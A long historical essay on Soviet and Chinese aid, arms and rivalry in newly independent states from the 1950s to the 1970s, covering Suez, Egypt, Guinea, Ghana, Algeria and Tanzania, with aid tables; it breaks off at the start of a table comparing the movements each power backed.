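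In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October by arrangement with Britain and France, which began bombing two days later. Moscow was putting down a revolt in Hungary and was slow to react. Soviet tanks moved into Budapest on 4 November, and late the next day the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent the attackers letters that hinted at the use of rockets. The following morning the British cabinet decided on a ceasefire. In 1961 Khrushchev said that the Soviet warning had stopped the war.

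The timing fits Khrushchev's story, but American financial pressure explains it better. The British cabinet also faced a run on the pound that morning, and the United States would not help support the currency until Britain stopped fighting. Telepneva and most historians conclude that the outcome hinged on Washington's refusal to back its allies, while Moscow won a major public relations victory. Khrushchev's own statements also weaken his claim. He said he had told British leaders in London before the war that the Soviet Union would not be neutral, and they attacked anyway. In a 1957 interview with an Egyptian editor, he claimed only that his later warning played "no little part" in ending the attack.

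Khrushchev's claim about Indochina was better supported. He argued that American forces had stayed out because American leaders knew that if they intervened, China and the Soviet Union would give Vietnam the same kind of help. In the spring of 1954, President Eisenhower's government considered air strikes to save Dien Bien Phu, and American officials worried that Chinese troops might enter the war, as they had in Korea. But Eisenhower also wanted the support of Congress and a British contribution, and Britain refused to take part. Fear of a communist response, mainly from China, was therefore one of several reasons the United States stayed out.

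At Geneva in 1954, fear of American intervention had also restrained the communist side. Vietnam's protection from such intervention did not last. From 1965 the United States sent large ground forces to South Vietnam, although Soviet nuclear forces were by then much stronger than in 1954, but it did not invade the North.

### National democracy

Most new states had leaders who were neither communists nor friends of the West. The 81 parties had agreed to call the more promising of these states "national democracies", meaning non-communist states that opposed the West and might move towards socialism. Such a state was to defend its political and economic independence, stay out of Western alliances, refuse foreign bases and allow its citizens democratic freedoms, including the freedom to form parties.

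Soviet scholars backed the idea by reviving Lenin's suggestion that poor countries might skip capitalism with Soviet help. They called this "noncapitalist development" and expected it to come through state industry and state farms. An army officer or a schoolteacher could begin it, so a country did not have to wait for a large working class. Khrushchev told local communists to support such leaders' useful reforms while explaining to people that the reforms were "far from being socialist". In time the working class was supposed to take the lead.

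This was close to the temporary alliance that Lenin had proposed in 1920, except that the ally now had the power to arrest communists. Nasser began mass arrests of Egyptian communists at the start of 1959. Khrushchev criticised him in public, and the two men quarrelled for months. But in 1960 Moscow agreed to finance the second stage of his dam at Aswan, even though many of the communists were still in prison and Egypt plainly failed the test of democratic freedoms.

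The State Department document describes Khrushchev as defending the courting of nationalist leaders even if it meant sacrificing the local communist parties, while the Chinese wanted him to help such leaders less and work harder to bring them down. His choice is easy to understand in Egypt. The communists there were few and divided, with little hope of power, whereas Nasser controlled the canal and was the Baghdad Pact's loudest opponent in the Arab world. Khrushchev could accept the risk of desertion that had worried Roy, because Nasser was useful to him without being a communist revolutionary. Nasser released most of the prisoners in 1964, shortly before Khrushchev visited Egypt, and the Egyptian communists dissolved their party the following year.

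## What did newly independent states get from Moscow, and on what terms?

Khrushchev's offer of equipment to new states led to many aid agreements, but the recipients got much less than they were promised. According to the CIA's *Aid and Trade Activities of Communist Countries in Less Developed Areas* (1971), communist governments promised $11.9 billion in economic aid to poorer non-communist countries between 1954 and 1970, but those countries used only $5 billion in that period. The Soviet Union promised $7.1 billion and delivered $3.5 billion, and Eastern Europe and China accounted for the rest.

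These are the seven countries with the largest promises, in millions of dollars from all communist donors:

| Recipient | Economic aid extended | Economic aid drawn | Military aid extended | Military aid drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1,681 | 947 | 2,500 | 2,300 |
| India | 1,999 | 1,131 | 1,000 | 675 |
| Indonesia | 711 | 307 | 1,325 | 1,075 |
| Iraq | 536 | 163 | 800 | 575 |
| Iran | 1,010 | 292 | 300 | 100 |
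| Afghanistan | 739 | 590 | 300 | 290 |
| Syria | 439 | 231 | 600 | 535 |
| All recipients | 11,861 | 5,035 | 7,695 | 6,315 |

Kanet (2010) points out in *Four Decades of Soviet Economic Assistance* that Moscow concentrated its aid on the Middle East and South Asia because those regions mattered to its own security. Iran and Afghanistan had never been colonies, but both bordered the Soviet Union. Africa received only about $650 million in economic aid, 13 per cent of the total.

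Recipients drew 82 per cent of the military aid offered but only 42 per cent of the economic aid. Tanks could arrive by ship within months of an agreement, while building a steel mill required surveys, a site, roads and local money for wages and cement. Some credits also became less useful over time. In 1970 India still had about $250 million in Soviet credits for heavy industry that it could not use, partly because Indian factories could by then make much of the equipment themselves.

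### How good are the figures?

The Soviet Union published no full accounts of its aid, so American officials estimated the totals. They counted aid as extended once both sides had initialled an agreement, and included only loans with at least five years to repay. For 1970 they estimated deliveries largely from construction schedules. Figures for single years could change substantially. The Economic Intelligence Committee's *Aid and Trade Activities of Communist Countries in Less Developed Areas* (1966) put new Soviet economic aid in 1965 at $659 million, but the CIA's later figure for the same year was $371 million.

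The totals are more reliable. Horvath (1970), in *Economic Aid Flow from the USSR*, recounted the first fifteen years and found errors in the American figures, including $125 million counted twice. His total for Soviet deliveries was $2.7 billion, compared with $2.8 billion in the CIA's table for the same years. The two counts are not fully independent, since Western estimates all started from Soviet announcements of loans. But Soviet archives support the CIA's figures on Indonesia. The historian Ragna Boden, cited by Kanet, found in the archives that almost 90 per cent of Soviet aid to Indonesia under Sukarno was military, and the share in the CIA's figures for Soviet deliveries is 89 per cent.

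In 1960–62, Western governments provided less-developed countries with about fourteen times as much aid as the communist countries delivered. Western aid averaged $5.6 billion a year, according to NATO's *Ninth Report on the Sino-Soviet Economic Offensive in the Less-Developed Countries*. Nearly half of it came as grants. The CIA's *Communist Economic Aid Extended to LDCs, 1954-73* (1974) puts the grant share of communist economic aid at only about 5 per cent between 1954 and 1973.

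NATO estimated that economic aid cost the communist countries barely more than 0.1 per cent of their national income in 1963, but the aid consisted largely of machinery that their own factories needed. Horvath quotes a Soviet official who told a party meeting in 1959 that he had been "happy and proud" to see the finest Soviet electrical equipment in India. Back home, he had asked himself whether Soviet factories commonly had such equipment and concluded that they apparently did not.

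### Loans repaid in cotton and cocoa

Soviet credits usually ran for 12 years at 2.5 per cent interest, with repayment starting only after the project was complete. On a $100 million loan, equal yearly payments at that rate come to about $9.7 million, compared with $11.9 million at 6 per cent.

What the borrower could pay with was just as important. A country that lived by selling cotton or cocoa earned few dollars or pounds, which it needed for fuel, food and spare parts. Moscow often accepted local currency or crops instead, so a government could buy turbines with cotton even in a year when Western buyers did not want it. The British Foreign Office was already worried in late 1955, when it called Soviet loans a "sinister new phenomenon very attractive to small countries" (Iandolo 2012, *The rise and fall of the ‘Soviet Model of Development’*).

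The credits usually paid for complete projects. Soviet engineers surveyed the site, shipped the machinery, supervised construction and trained the workers. In 1970 about 10,300 Soviet technicians were working in the recipient countries. The Soviet Union asked for no shares in the finished plant, no profits and no part in running it. This appealed to governments that had just escaped foreign rule and saw Western private investment as a continuation of it. Military aid was even cheaper. NATO estimated that discounts and grants covered about 40 per cent of its value, and credit covered the rest.

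Borrowers could spend Soviet credits only on Soviet goods and services, so the credits did not cover local costs. In Ghana, Moscow had to lend the government $22 million worth of ordinary goods to sell locally so that it could pay for wages and materials. NATO also found that communist countries often bought less of a crop than they had agreed to, and did not always pay a good price. NATO had reason to look for such faults, but it still expected poor countries to keep selling to the communist bloc because Western prices for their crops had been falling.

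By the end of 1965 the recipients of economic aid owed the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe about $2 billion. The Economic Intelligence Committee reported that several could not meet their payments and had to ask for more time. Moscow was also starting to lend on stricter terms. Most of its new economic credits in 1970 ran for only 8 to 10 years at 3 to 4 per cent interest, and some required a down payment.

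### Egypt: arms and a dam

Egypt's first big purchase was weapons. Nasser wanted tanks and aircraft to face Israel, and Western governments would not sell them on terms he would accept. Moscow at first declined to supply him directly and passed his request to Czechoslovakia, according to a Czechoslovak report from July 1955 (Kohout 1955). The weapons were still Soviet, but selling them through Prague made Moscow's role less conspicuous.

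Nasser announced Egypt's arms deal with Czechoslovakia on 27 September 1955. The Center for Israel Education's *Nasser and Naguib* values the deal at more than $83 million, while the Historical Dictionary of Israel's *Czechoslovakian-Egyptian Arms Deal* gives about $320 million, interest-free and payable in cotton over 12 years. Different price lists might explain the gap, since communist suppliers often sold arms far below full price.

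In the short run the weapons made Egypt less safe. Laron uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* to show that the Egyptian army had serious trouble absorbing the weapons. Israel attacked in October 1956, and most historians think it did so partly because it feared what Egypt would do with them.

Nasser also wanted a high dam at Aswan to store the Nile's floodwater for farming and to generate electricity. The United States and Britain offered to help pay for it but withdrew in July 1956, and Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal a week later. Moscow agreed at the end of 1958 to finance the first stage, and in total it provided $325 million in credit for the dam. About 1,500 Soviet technicians were working on the main dam and the power grid in 1965, and construction finished in July 1970. The dam supplied around half of Egypt's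 electricity in the following years, and its reservoir displaced some 100,000 Nubians in Egypt and Sudan.

Aswan became the best-known Soviet aid project, but about three-quarters of what the Soviet Union delivered to Egypt by 1970 was military. Egypt lost much of its equipment in another war with Israel in 1967, and Moscow replaced it. In 1970 alone, the Soviet Union promised Egypt $650 million in arms, and some 6,500 Soviet military technicians were in the country. By 1969 communist countries were buying more than half of Egypt's exports. Paying for Soviet arms with cotton had helped Egypt when it was short of hard currency, but it may also have prolonged the shortage, because that cotton could not be sold for dollars.

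### Guinea after the French left

In September 1958 President Charles de Gaulle gave France's African colonies a choice between joining a new French Community and becoming independent immediately. Only Guinea, led by Ahmed Sékou Touré, chose independence. The French administration left within weeks, taking what it could and destroying some of the rest. French firms stopped trading with the country. Touré hoped for American help, but France lobbied Washington against it and the Americans were slow to respond.

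In March 1959 Czechoslovakia sent Guinea two shiploads of arms free of charge, with 18 advisers. That August the Soviet Union agreed to give Guinea a credit of 140 million roubles ($35 million). Soviet specialists were to draw up the list of projects, which gave them an unusually large part in planning the country's economy. Moscow also invited a Guinean delegation to Soviet Azerbaijan, which was largely Muslim like Guinea, to see what Soviet methods could achieve. The American ambassador, whose memoir is on the website webGuinée, left Guinea in 1961 regretting that he had never had such a credit to offer.

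Guinea became more dependent on this help in March 1960, when Touré left the French currency zone and introduced money that nobody abroad would accept. Barter with communist countries then became its main source of basic goods. Soviet officials had doubts about the new currency but bought more Guinean coffee and fruit to keep the country's economy running.

Both sides soon had complaints. Soviet observers blamed Guinean officials for delays and rising costs, and resented paying for a large stadium, a presidential palace and work on Conakry airport, which did little for the economy. Guinean banana merchants discovered they could have got a better deal in Western Europe, according to Time's *Guinea*. The friendship continued in public. In September 1961, Khrushchev told Guinea's ambassador that the two countries were travelling together in the fight against colonialism, according to the Soviet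 record, *Reception of Sory Kaba, Ambassador of the Republic of Guinea* (1961).

Three months later Touré accused the Soviet ambassador, Daniil Solod, of taking part in a plot against him and expelled Solod. The departure may have been more orderly. The Press (1961), a New Zealand newspaper, carried an unofficial account in which a Guinean envoy asked Moscow to recall Solod for good and Moscow agreed. In October 1962 Touré also refused to let Soviet aircraft bound for Cuba land in Guinea, although the Soviet Union had put money into Conakry's airport.

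Touré could break with the Soviet ambassador because France and the United States were by then willing to talk to him, but he did not break with the Soviet Union. Moscow signed a new arms agreement with Guinea in 1965, and in 1970 the CIA counted 500 Soviet technicians there and reported that Soviet work had begun on the country's bauxite (aluminium ore). Iandolo's claim that Guinea got no more Soviet aid after the break with the ambassador can therefore only be true of the next few years.

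### Ghana and the Soviet model

Ghana started with more choices. When it became independent in 1957, Britain still bought most of its cocoa, and a British general commanded its army. Its prime minister, Kwame Nkrumah, hoped that Britain and the United States would help finance a dam on the Volta River. Both governments pressed him to keep the Russians at a distance, and a Soviet ambassador did not arrive until 1959. That year Moscow offered to trade machinery for cocoa. The London-based company that marketed Ghana's crop insisted on setting the price itself and would not fix it in advance, which made barter virtually impossible.

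Soviet officials wanted Ghana and Guinea to be showcases for noncapitalist development. A government committee in Moscow had drawn up a plan based on Soviet experience in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Under the plan, a country would first build a mechanised agriculture of state and collective farms, then invest in infrastructure and factories. It would protect its new industry by nationalising existing firms and keeping most foreign capital out. W. Arthur Lewis, Nkrumah's economic adviser until 1959, had instead recommended that Ghana give foreign investors unrestricted access for at least five to ten years.

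Nkrumah became president of Ghana in 1960 and had more freedom to follow his own ideas. That August the Soviet Union lent Ghana 160 million roubles and agreed to take cocoa at above the market price. Ghanaian delegations toured Soviet factories and state farms and came home "starry-eyed", according to the British high commissioner.

Iandolo argues that Moscow lost faith in the project in 1961. Guinea had proved costly, and the fall of Lumumba in the Congo had shown that economic aid could not protect a friendly government from Western intervention. One piece of his evidence is weak. He treats a second credit to Ghana, of 38 million roubles in November 1961, as a sharp cut, but the Soviet Union had introduced a new rouble that January, officially worth $1.11 instead of 25 cents. At the official rates, the second credit was worth $42 million, slightly more than the first, which was worth $40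 million. These figures also fit the CIA's total of $93 million in Soviet economic aid extended to Ghana by 1970.

Moscow's later treatment of Ghana is better evidence. It bargained harder over cocoa, trained fewer Ghanaian officers and in 1964 refused to help set up an investment bank. The Ghanaians were disappointed too. When Soviet experts presented their plan for state farms in 1962, Nkrumah's government thought the cost too high and the Soviet contribution too small. Moscow reduced the cost but would not promise a Soviet manager for every farm. A fishing complex at the port of Tema was still far from finished in late 1963, and nobody had worked out what it would cost. The army overthrew Nkrumah in 1966. By 1970 Ghana had drawn only $31 million of its Soviet credits, and 15 Soviet technicians remained in the country.

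The Congo may have mattered less than Iandolo thinks. New Soviet economic aid to all countries fell from $551 million in 1961 to $70 million in 1962, while the Soviet economy was slowing. By 1964 it had risen to $825 million, including $215 million for Africa. Moscow was still interested in Africa, although it no longer saw Ghana as a model.

### Scholarships

Between 1956 and 1970, about 47,300 students from poorer non-communist countries went to study in communist ones, 25,800 of them in the Soviet Union and most of the others in Eastern Europe. Nearly half were African. By the end of 1970, roughly half had graduated, and most of the rest were still studying. NATO estimated in 1963 that the West had eight to ten times as many such students and trainees. But Western scholarships tended to go to pupils of good mission schools and did not always cover living costs, while Soviet scholarships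 paid for travel, food, lodging and sometimes clothes.

By the end of the 1960s, about a quarter of these students in the Soviet Union attended the Peoples' Friendship University, renamed after Lumumba in 1961. Khrushchev wanted it to serve talented young people from poor families. *The Lumumba University in Moscow* (Katsakioris 2019) shows how this aim made teaching difficult. A quarter of the first intake had not finished secondary school, and in 1963–64 some 40 per cent of all students were still in preparatory classes. Courses were a year shorter than at other Soviet universities, so students had 36 hours of classes a week instead of 30. About two-thirds of those who enrolled in the first seven years eventually graduated.

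Some students were delighted. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Friendship University* quotes a student newspaper in which one from Ceylon wrote that he could make himself understood in Russian after three months. Others complained of racism, political indoctrination, poor housing and limits on their movements. In its early years the university held students' passports. After a Ghanaian student died in Moscow in unexplained circumstances in December 1963, nearly 400 Africans marched on Red Square to protest against racism. Many also disliked the idea of a separate university for people from poor countries, and African students at other Soviet universities called it a "colonial establishment".

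Their governments objected mainly to the university recruiting many of its students through communist parties and opposition movements, without asking the state. Algeria's National Liberation Front had gladly sent students this way while it was fighting France, but once in power it asked Moscow to stop. Several Arab governments refused to recognise the university's degrees. One Tunisian graduate could work only as a trainee doctor, while compatriots with degrees from other Soviet universities practised as specialists. Racial prejudice played a part, since some Tunisian and Iraqi officials looked down on the university as a place for black Africans. But the medical course really was too short, and only 12 per cent of its students had done their year of hospital training. The university lengthened its courses in 1972, and most sub-Saharan governments came to accept its degrees.

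Moscow had hoped to educate a friendly elite. In 1970 the CIA believed that few graduates of communist universities had reached positions of influence at home, though most were still young. A Soviet education did not guarantee loyalty either. A Bolivian communist who had studied medicine at Lumumba University said that by 1971 most of its Bolivian graduates had good careers and had left the party or become Maoists.

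### What Moscow gained

Aid did not produce communist governments. NATO could not name one recipient where it had done so by 1963, and noted that Iraq and Guinea, where communist influence had gone furthest, had since moved back towards the West. But NATO thought aid had encouraged neutral policies and that Soviet arms had won Moscow considerable influence in the Middle East.

At the United Nations the new states usually voted with Moscow on colonial questions, but they opposed colonialism whether or not they received Soviet loans. They were less likely to support Moscow when only Soviet interests were at stake. In 1960 Khrushchev proposed replacing the secretary-general with a committee of three, and Nehru would not support him, although India was the largest recipient of Soviet economic aid. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the General Assembly called for foreign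 troops to leave the country. India, Syria, Algeria and Guinea abstained, while Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq and Ghana voted for the resolution.

Moscow found bases just as hard to secure. Indonesia received more than $1 billion in communist arms, many of them for its campaign to take West New Guinea from the Dutch, but gave Moscow no permanent base. The Soviet navy gained access to Egyptian ports after the 1967 war, when Egypt badly needed new weapons, but lost that access in the 1970s.

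Trade was a steadier but modest gain. Soviet trade with poorer countries grew from about $1.8 billion in 1968 to $2.3 billion in 1969, and brought in cotton, rubber, cocoa and coffee that the Soviet Union would otherwise have had to buy with hard currency. But poorer countries still accounted for less than a tenth of communist countries' foreign trade. The most promising customers were not always the most anticolonial ones. Iran, a monarchy allied with the West, began paying for Soviet machinery in 1970 with natural gas, delivered through a pipeline that Soviet engineers had helped build. By then Moscow had extended more economic aid to Iran, Turkey and Pakistan ($1.2 billion), all members of the alliance that grew out of the Baghdad Pact, than to all of Africa ($1.1 billion).

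## What did China offer, and what did its rivalry with Moscow change?

Soviet loans to allies of the West, such as Iran and Turkey, exposed Moscow to the charge that it cared more about peaceful borders than about revolution. Chinese communists had been making a similar charge since the late 1950s. The Chinese and Soviet parties disagreed about how much to risk for colonial revolts, and in 1963 they began to argue about it in public. This dispute contributed to the Sino-Soviet split, the break between the two largest communist states, but the split also had causes unrelated to the colonies. Mao Zedong, China's leader, resented Khrushchev's attack on Stalin in 1956. Khrushchev stopped helping China build nuclear weapons in 1959 and withdrew Soviet engineers from Chinese factories a year later.

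### The open letters of 1963

On 14 July 1963 the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party replied to a Chinese letter of June with an open letter in the party newspaper, *Pravda* (CPSU Central Committee, 1963). The reply was mainly about nuclear war. Chinese leaders had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger", and a Chinese collection of articles had promised that a far higher civilisation would rise on the ruins of imperialism. The Soviet leaders asked who would be left to build it. They argued that a nuclear war would kill millions of workers for every capitalist.

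Soviet leaders repeated Khrushchev's view that anticolonial wars were unavoidable, and listed Vietnam, Egypt, Iraq, Algeria, Yemen and Cuba among the countries they had helped. But they rejected a "new theory", which they attributed to Beijing, that liberation movements mattered more in the fight against imperialism than the socialist countries or the workers of Europe. They thought China was using this theory to win popularity in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that it would cut the movements off from their strongest allies.

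They also accused China of dividing the movement by race. At a conference of Asian and African organisations in Moshi, Tanganyika, the head of the Chinese delegation had told Soviet representatives that "whites have no business here". At a journalists' conference in Jakarta, Chinese delegates had tried to deny Soviet journalists full status because the Soviet Union was not an Asian country.

China's main party newspaper and journal, People's Daily and Red Flag, replied in October with *Apologists Of Neo-Colonialism* (1963). Soviet writers had claimed that only 50 million people still lived under colonial rule and that its abolition had entered the "final phase". The Chinese editors answered that many new states had merely exchanged an old colonial master for a new one, usually the United States. In their view, Moscow's remedies of peaceful competition, economic aid, disarmament and United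 Nations action all meant that colonised people should wait for somebody else to free them. Khrushchev had suggested, for example, that 8 to 10 per cent of the world's military spending could end hunger and disease in poor countries within twenty years, which the editors called "opium for the people". By his own figures, that share was about $10 to $12 billion a year, roughly what all communist countries together promised in economic aid in total between 1954 and 1970.

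The editors' main examples were Algeria and the Congo. In July 1960 the Soviet Union voted to send UN troops to the Congo and helped transport them. In 1961 it persuaded Lumumba's deputy, Antoine Gizenga, to join a government that later imprisoned him. The editors did not mention that Soviet and Czechoslovak intelligence had secretly helped Lumumba's followers that same year.

On race, they replied that the divide was between oppressed peoples and a handful of imperialists, whatever their colour. They compared Soviet warnings about China to the "Yellow Peril" of the German emperor William II. But they did not address what Chinese delegates had said in Moshi and Jakarta.

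The charge about nuclear war also had some basis. In 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist parties that if half of humanity died in such a war, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. But China acted much more cautiously than his words suggest. In Africa it mostly provided light weapons, instructors and loans, and it had not fought a Western army since the Korean War.

### Two ideas of revolution

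Friedman (2015), in *Shadow Cold War*, traces the rivalry to a difference between the two revolutions. He argues that the Soviet revolution was mainly directed against capitalism and the Chinese one mainly against imperialism, and that the programme each country offered new states reflected this difference. Soviet advisers recommended the kind of state-run industrial economy that Stalin had exported to China. The Chinese put more weight on removing foreign businesses and raising living standards quickly through light industry, and were willing to leave small private traders alone.

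The 1963 articles partly support this. Soviet writers thought that economic development had become the central task in countries already independent. The Chinese editors replied that the struggle against imperialism still came first and often had to be armed.

But the same Chinese article insisted that communists should lead the liberation struggle, and attacked the idea of building socialism under a "reactionary nationalist like Nehru". China was taking the stricter line on class, close to Roy's in 1920, while Moscow was financing a dam for a president who had jailed communists. *Two Revolutions, One International Legal Order* (Loefflad 2019), a review of the book, describes the two strategies as only "predominantly" anti-capitalist and anti-imperialist, and the qualification is necessary. Friedman's distinction explains what the two governments recommended better than whom they supported.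 China also had no seat at the United Nations and no relations with the United States or France, so it could encourage a revolt against France with little harm to its diplomacy.

### Who recognised Algeria?

Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN) had been fighting France since November 1954. Its leaders were not communists. *The Algerian Revolution and the Communist Bloc* (Asselin, 2015) cites one of their documents, which described members of the Algerian Communist Party as "counter-revolutionaries". But the FLN's leaders were willing to take help from communist states, and on 19 September 1958 they proclaimed a provisional government, the GPRA, partly to make such help easier to get.

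China recognised the Algerian provisional government (GPRA) three days after it was formed, as the GPRA's list of recognitions (1959) shows. North Korea and North Vietnam followed within the week. The Soviet Union was not on the list. In October 1960 it gave the GPRA de facto recognition, dealing with it as a government without formally accepting it as one. It granted full recognition only in March 1962, once France had signed a ceasefire.

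China recognised the Algerians quickly, during a dispute with Moscow about the Middle East. When American troops landed in Lebanon in July 1958, Khrushchev gave only diplomatic support to the Arab side. Mao reportedly said that moral support was not enough, and on 23 August China began shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, whom the United States protected. Connelly (2002), in *A Diplomatic Revolution*, thinks Mao's main motive for the shelling was probably to rouse his own people for the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise rapidly. Recognising the Algerians a month later was a much safer way to show that China did more than Moscow.

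Moscow had more to lose than Beijing by antagonizing France. In September 1958, the month the GPRA was formed, de Gaulle warned the United States and Britain that France would cooperate less in NATO unless they gave it an equal voice. A Soviet leader who wanted to weaken NATO had good reason not to offend him. Khrushchev had told *Le Figaro* that March that he wanted France to become "still greater".

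The French Communist Party was another obstacle. It was one of the largest parties in France, and many of its voters did not want to lose Algeria. In 1956 its deputies voted to give the government special powers to fight the revolt. The Chinese editors quoted the party's leader, Maurice Thorez, as saying that Algeria could supply France with a million sheep a year.

### Arms for Algeria

The Chinese editors accused Moscow of withholding support from the Algerians "for a long period". This was unfair, because Soviet weapons had reached the FLN through Egypt and Syria between 1956 and 1958. Moscow hid its role so well that the Algerians apparently had no full record of what it had sent, and on 24 August 1960 an Algerian minister asked the Soviet ambassador in Cairo for a list.

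The minister's report to the GPRA's prime minister (1960) shows how careful Moscow still was. Moscow had promised more weapons, but the ambassador said it had no reliable way to deliver them and the Algerians would have to find one. The minister concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid any international responsibility. Moscow also declined to ask other socialist countries for money for Algeria. It did offer supplies from the Soviet Red Cross and trade unions, training for 120 workers and places in youth camps for 15 orphans.

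The minister saw the Chinese ambassador on the same day. They discussed customs duties, 5,000 pairs of binoculars and the training of three radio technicians in Beijing. The Algerians wanted their supplies before the bad weather began in October, but the ambassador could not give them a date. A GPRA note of November 1960 lists the cargo one Chinese ship was about to bring, including 50,000 magazines for rifles and machine guns, mostly American types, and 4,000 shovels and pickaxes. An Algerian official wrote "do we really need this item?" beside the entry for five tons of dried pepper.

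Nobody knows exactly how much China sent the FLN. *Summary of Armament during the 1954 Revolution* (Bouzid 1996), which veterans of the FLN's supply service compiled without archives, reports that 13,000 tons of Chinese weapons arrived in Alexandria in July 1959. This figure is probably too high, or includes much besides weapons. It would be more than half the weight of all the Chinese aid that the Viet Minh received in four years. By Bouzid's figures, the FLN's convoys usually carried 300 to 400 tons a month from Egypt towards Algeria, so they would have needed about three years to move such a cargo, although the extra lorries they had in 1959 could have done it in about ten months. An appendix mentions a Chinese delivery of 20,000 American rifles, which would weigh roughly 100 tons without ammunition.

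The lorries drove about 2,600 kilometres through Egypt, Libya and Tunisia, travelling only at night in the last two. France had built electrified fences and minefields at the Algerian border to keep fighters and supplies out. The FLN attacked the fences with explosives and artillery but never opened a gap safe enough for regular supplies. It tried other routes, including one from Guinea through Mali that used camels and horses. Most of the foreign weapons therefore equipped an army that waited in Tunisia and Morocco, while the guerrillas inside Algeria grew weaker. The army outside was still useful because France had to keep large forces on the borders to keep it out.

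Moscow became more generous in the autumn of 1960. Khrushchev met Algerian leaders in New York, and the GPRA's *Development of Relations with Socialist Countries since March 19, 1961* (1961) records that the promised Soviet aid had arrived. The aid consisted of cash and large arms shipments to both borders. The Soviet Union had also agreed to train Algerian pilots. Czechoslovakia, which had hesitated because of its contacts with France, offered weapons as well.

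Competition with China was probably one reason the Soviet Union moved towards the Algerians. Khrushchev's de facto recognition of the Algerian provisional government (GPRA) came around the time that its president, Ferhat Abbas, visited Beijing. But Moscow also had less to lose by then. De Gaulle had accepted in September 1959 that Algerians should decide their own future, and Khrushchev's summit with Western leaders in Paris had collapsed in May 1960. The Soviet Union might have made the same move without any pressure from China, though perhaps later.

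### How the Algerians used their patrons

Even before communist help arrived, the Algerians tried to use the prospect of it to win better treatment from the West. In an October 1960 note, the GPRA told its diplomats abroad how to answer Western fears of communism. They were to describe the FLN as a democratic nationalist movement and compare its communist contacts to the alliance of Britain and the United States with Moscow against Hitler. They were also to say that fairer treatment by the West was the best way to keep an oppressed people from "sliding toward the socialist camp". Abbas was blunter in public. The Press reported his remark that most of the equipment captured from the French was American, so the Algerians had no reason to refuse weapons "from other hands".

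The Algerians wanted to worry the Americans, and they seem to have succeeded with some. In April 1961 Abdelhafid Boussouf, the minister in charge of arms, told a Chinese ambassador about a recent meeting with the American ambassador in Tunis. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes of Meeting between Boussouf, Benaouda, and Belhocine and the Chinese Ambassador* (1961), he said that the Americans wanted a compromise with France that would keep communists out. Boussouf had come to discuss weapons, so he also had a reason to let the Chinese know that Washington was interested. The ambassador advised him to keep fighting while negotiating.

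French leaders also took foreign backing seriously. Connelly quotes a British report that, shortly before returning to power in 1958, de Gaulle expected the length of the war to depend on how much outside support the FLN's leaders thought they had. If he was right, Chinese recognition could prolong the war even before any Chinese weapons reached the FLN.

Algeria's provisional government, the GPRA, thought China's support might not last. Its *Annex #1 to 'Development of Relations with Socialist Countries'* (1961) links China's support for colonial revolts to its isolation, and says China might abandon the Algerians if it entered the United Nations or established normal relations with France. The annex recommends sending a permanent representative to Beijing soon, to make a break more difficult. France did not recognise China until January 1964, eighteen months after Algeria became independent.

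After Algeria became independent, both China and the Soviet Union claimed credit for the victory. A pro-Soviet pamphlet on the Marxists Internet Archive quotes the Syrian Communist Party as saying in 1963 that the Algerians had fought with "first of all Soviet weapons". Algeria's new president, Ahmed Ben Bella, took money from both countries. According to Time's *Communists on Safari*, he hosted China's premier, Zhou Enlai, for a week just after sending an aid mission to Moscow. China lent Algeria $50 million, and the Soviet Union gave it a first military credit of about $100 million, according to Country Studies.

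### What a poor patron could afford

China's aid budget was small. China probably accounted for around 15 per cent of the economic aid that communist countries promised between 1954 and 1970, and it promised much of that in 1970. In 1960 it was hardly a donor outside the communist world. NATO's *The Economic Offensive of the Sino-Soviet Bloc* lists $841 million in communist aid from October 1959 to about the middle of 1960, including a Soviet credit of $287 million to Egypt and a Chinese grant of $21 million to Nepal.

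In the second half of 1960, NATO noted that China had begun to offer large interest-free credits. A $100 million loan on Moscow's usual terms carried about $17 million in total interest. China made these offers while the Great Leap Forward was causing a famine that killed millions of its people.

Zhou set out China's terms in January 1964, during a long tour of Africa. His eight principles promised aid without political conditions, through loans that carried little or no interest and could be extended if necessary. The aid was meant to make recipients self-reliant. China would choose projects that cost little and produced results quickly, supply good equipment at world prices, and train local people to run it. Chinese experts would also live at the same standard as local ones. This last promise saved China money and was meant to set its experts apart from Soviet as well as Western specialists,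 whose better housing and pay often caused resentment.

Guerrilla training cost China even less. Chinese communists had won their own war by organising peasants, and they could teach their methods to foreigners at military schools in China or send a few instructors abroad. They taught recruits to win over villagers before attacking, to get food and information from them, and to fight with light weapons and homemade explosives. This training suited African movements that had no tanks, and it suited China, which could not have supplied many. Chinese instructors worked at camps in Ghana until the army overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 and the new government expelled them.

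Tanzania then became the main base. It had a port, it bordered Mozambique, and its president, Julius Nyerere, welcomed movements from all over southern Africa. The Organisation of African Unity, founded in 1963 as an association of independent African states, ran its Liberation Committee from Dar es Salaam, the capital. Chinese instructors trained fighters of FRELIMO, the Mozambican movement, at Nachingwea and fighters of ZANU, one of the two Zimbabwean movements, at Itumbi. But China did not control the camps. Nyerere's government decided which movements could use its territory and handled weapons deliveries from both China and the Soviet Union.

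China's largest project in Africa was a railway of about 1,860 kilometres from Dar es Salaam to the Zambian copper region. Landlocked Zambia had to export its copper through countries under white rule. That dependence became riskier in 1965, when Rhodesia's white settlers declared independence from Britain to prevent majority rule. Western governments and the World Bank had judged a new line uneconomic, but China agreed to build it with an interest-free loan of about $400 million, more than Moscow had lent Egypt for the Aswan dam. Tens of thousands of Chinese workers and even more Africans built the line between 1970 and 1975. Tanzania and Zambia covered local costs partly by selling Chinese consumer goods, much as Ghana had done with Soviet ones.

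The railway gave Tanzania and Zambia, which both sheltered guerrillas, a route that no white government controlled. But Zambia still partly depended on its neighbours. Locomotives broke down, the port of Dar es Salaam was congested, and in 1978 Zambia reopened its route through Rhodesia to import fertiliser and export copper.

### Two patrons and divided movements

Competition between Moscow and Beijing helped a movement most when it had no strong rival at home. FRELIMO in Mozambique and the PAIGC in Guinea-Bissau received weapons and training from both. Where nationalists were already divided, each faction could find its own patron.

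| Country | Main movement supported by Moscow | Main movement supported by China |
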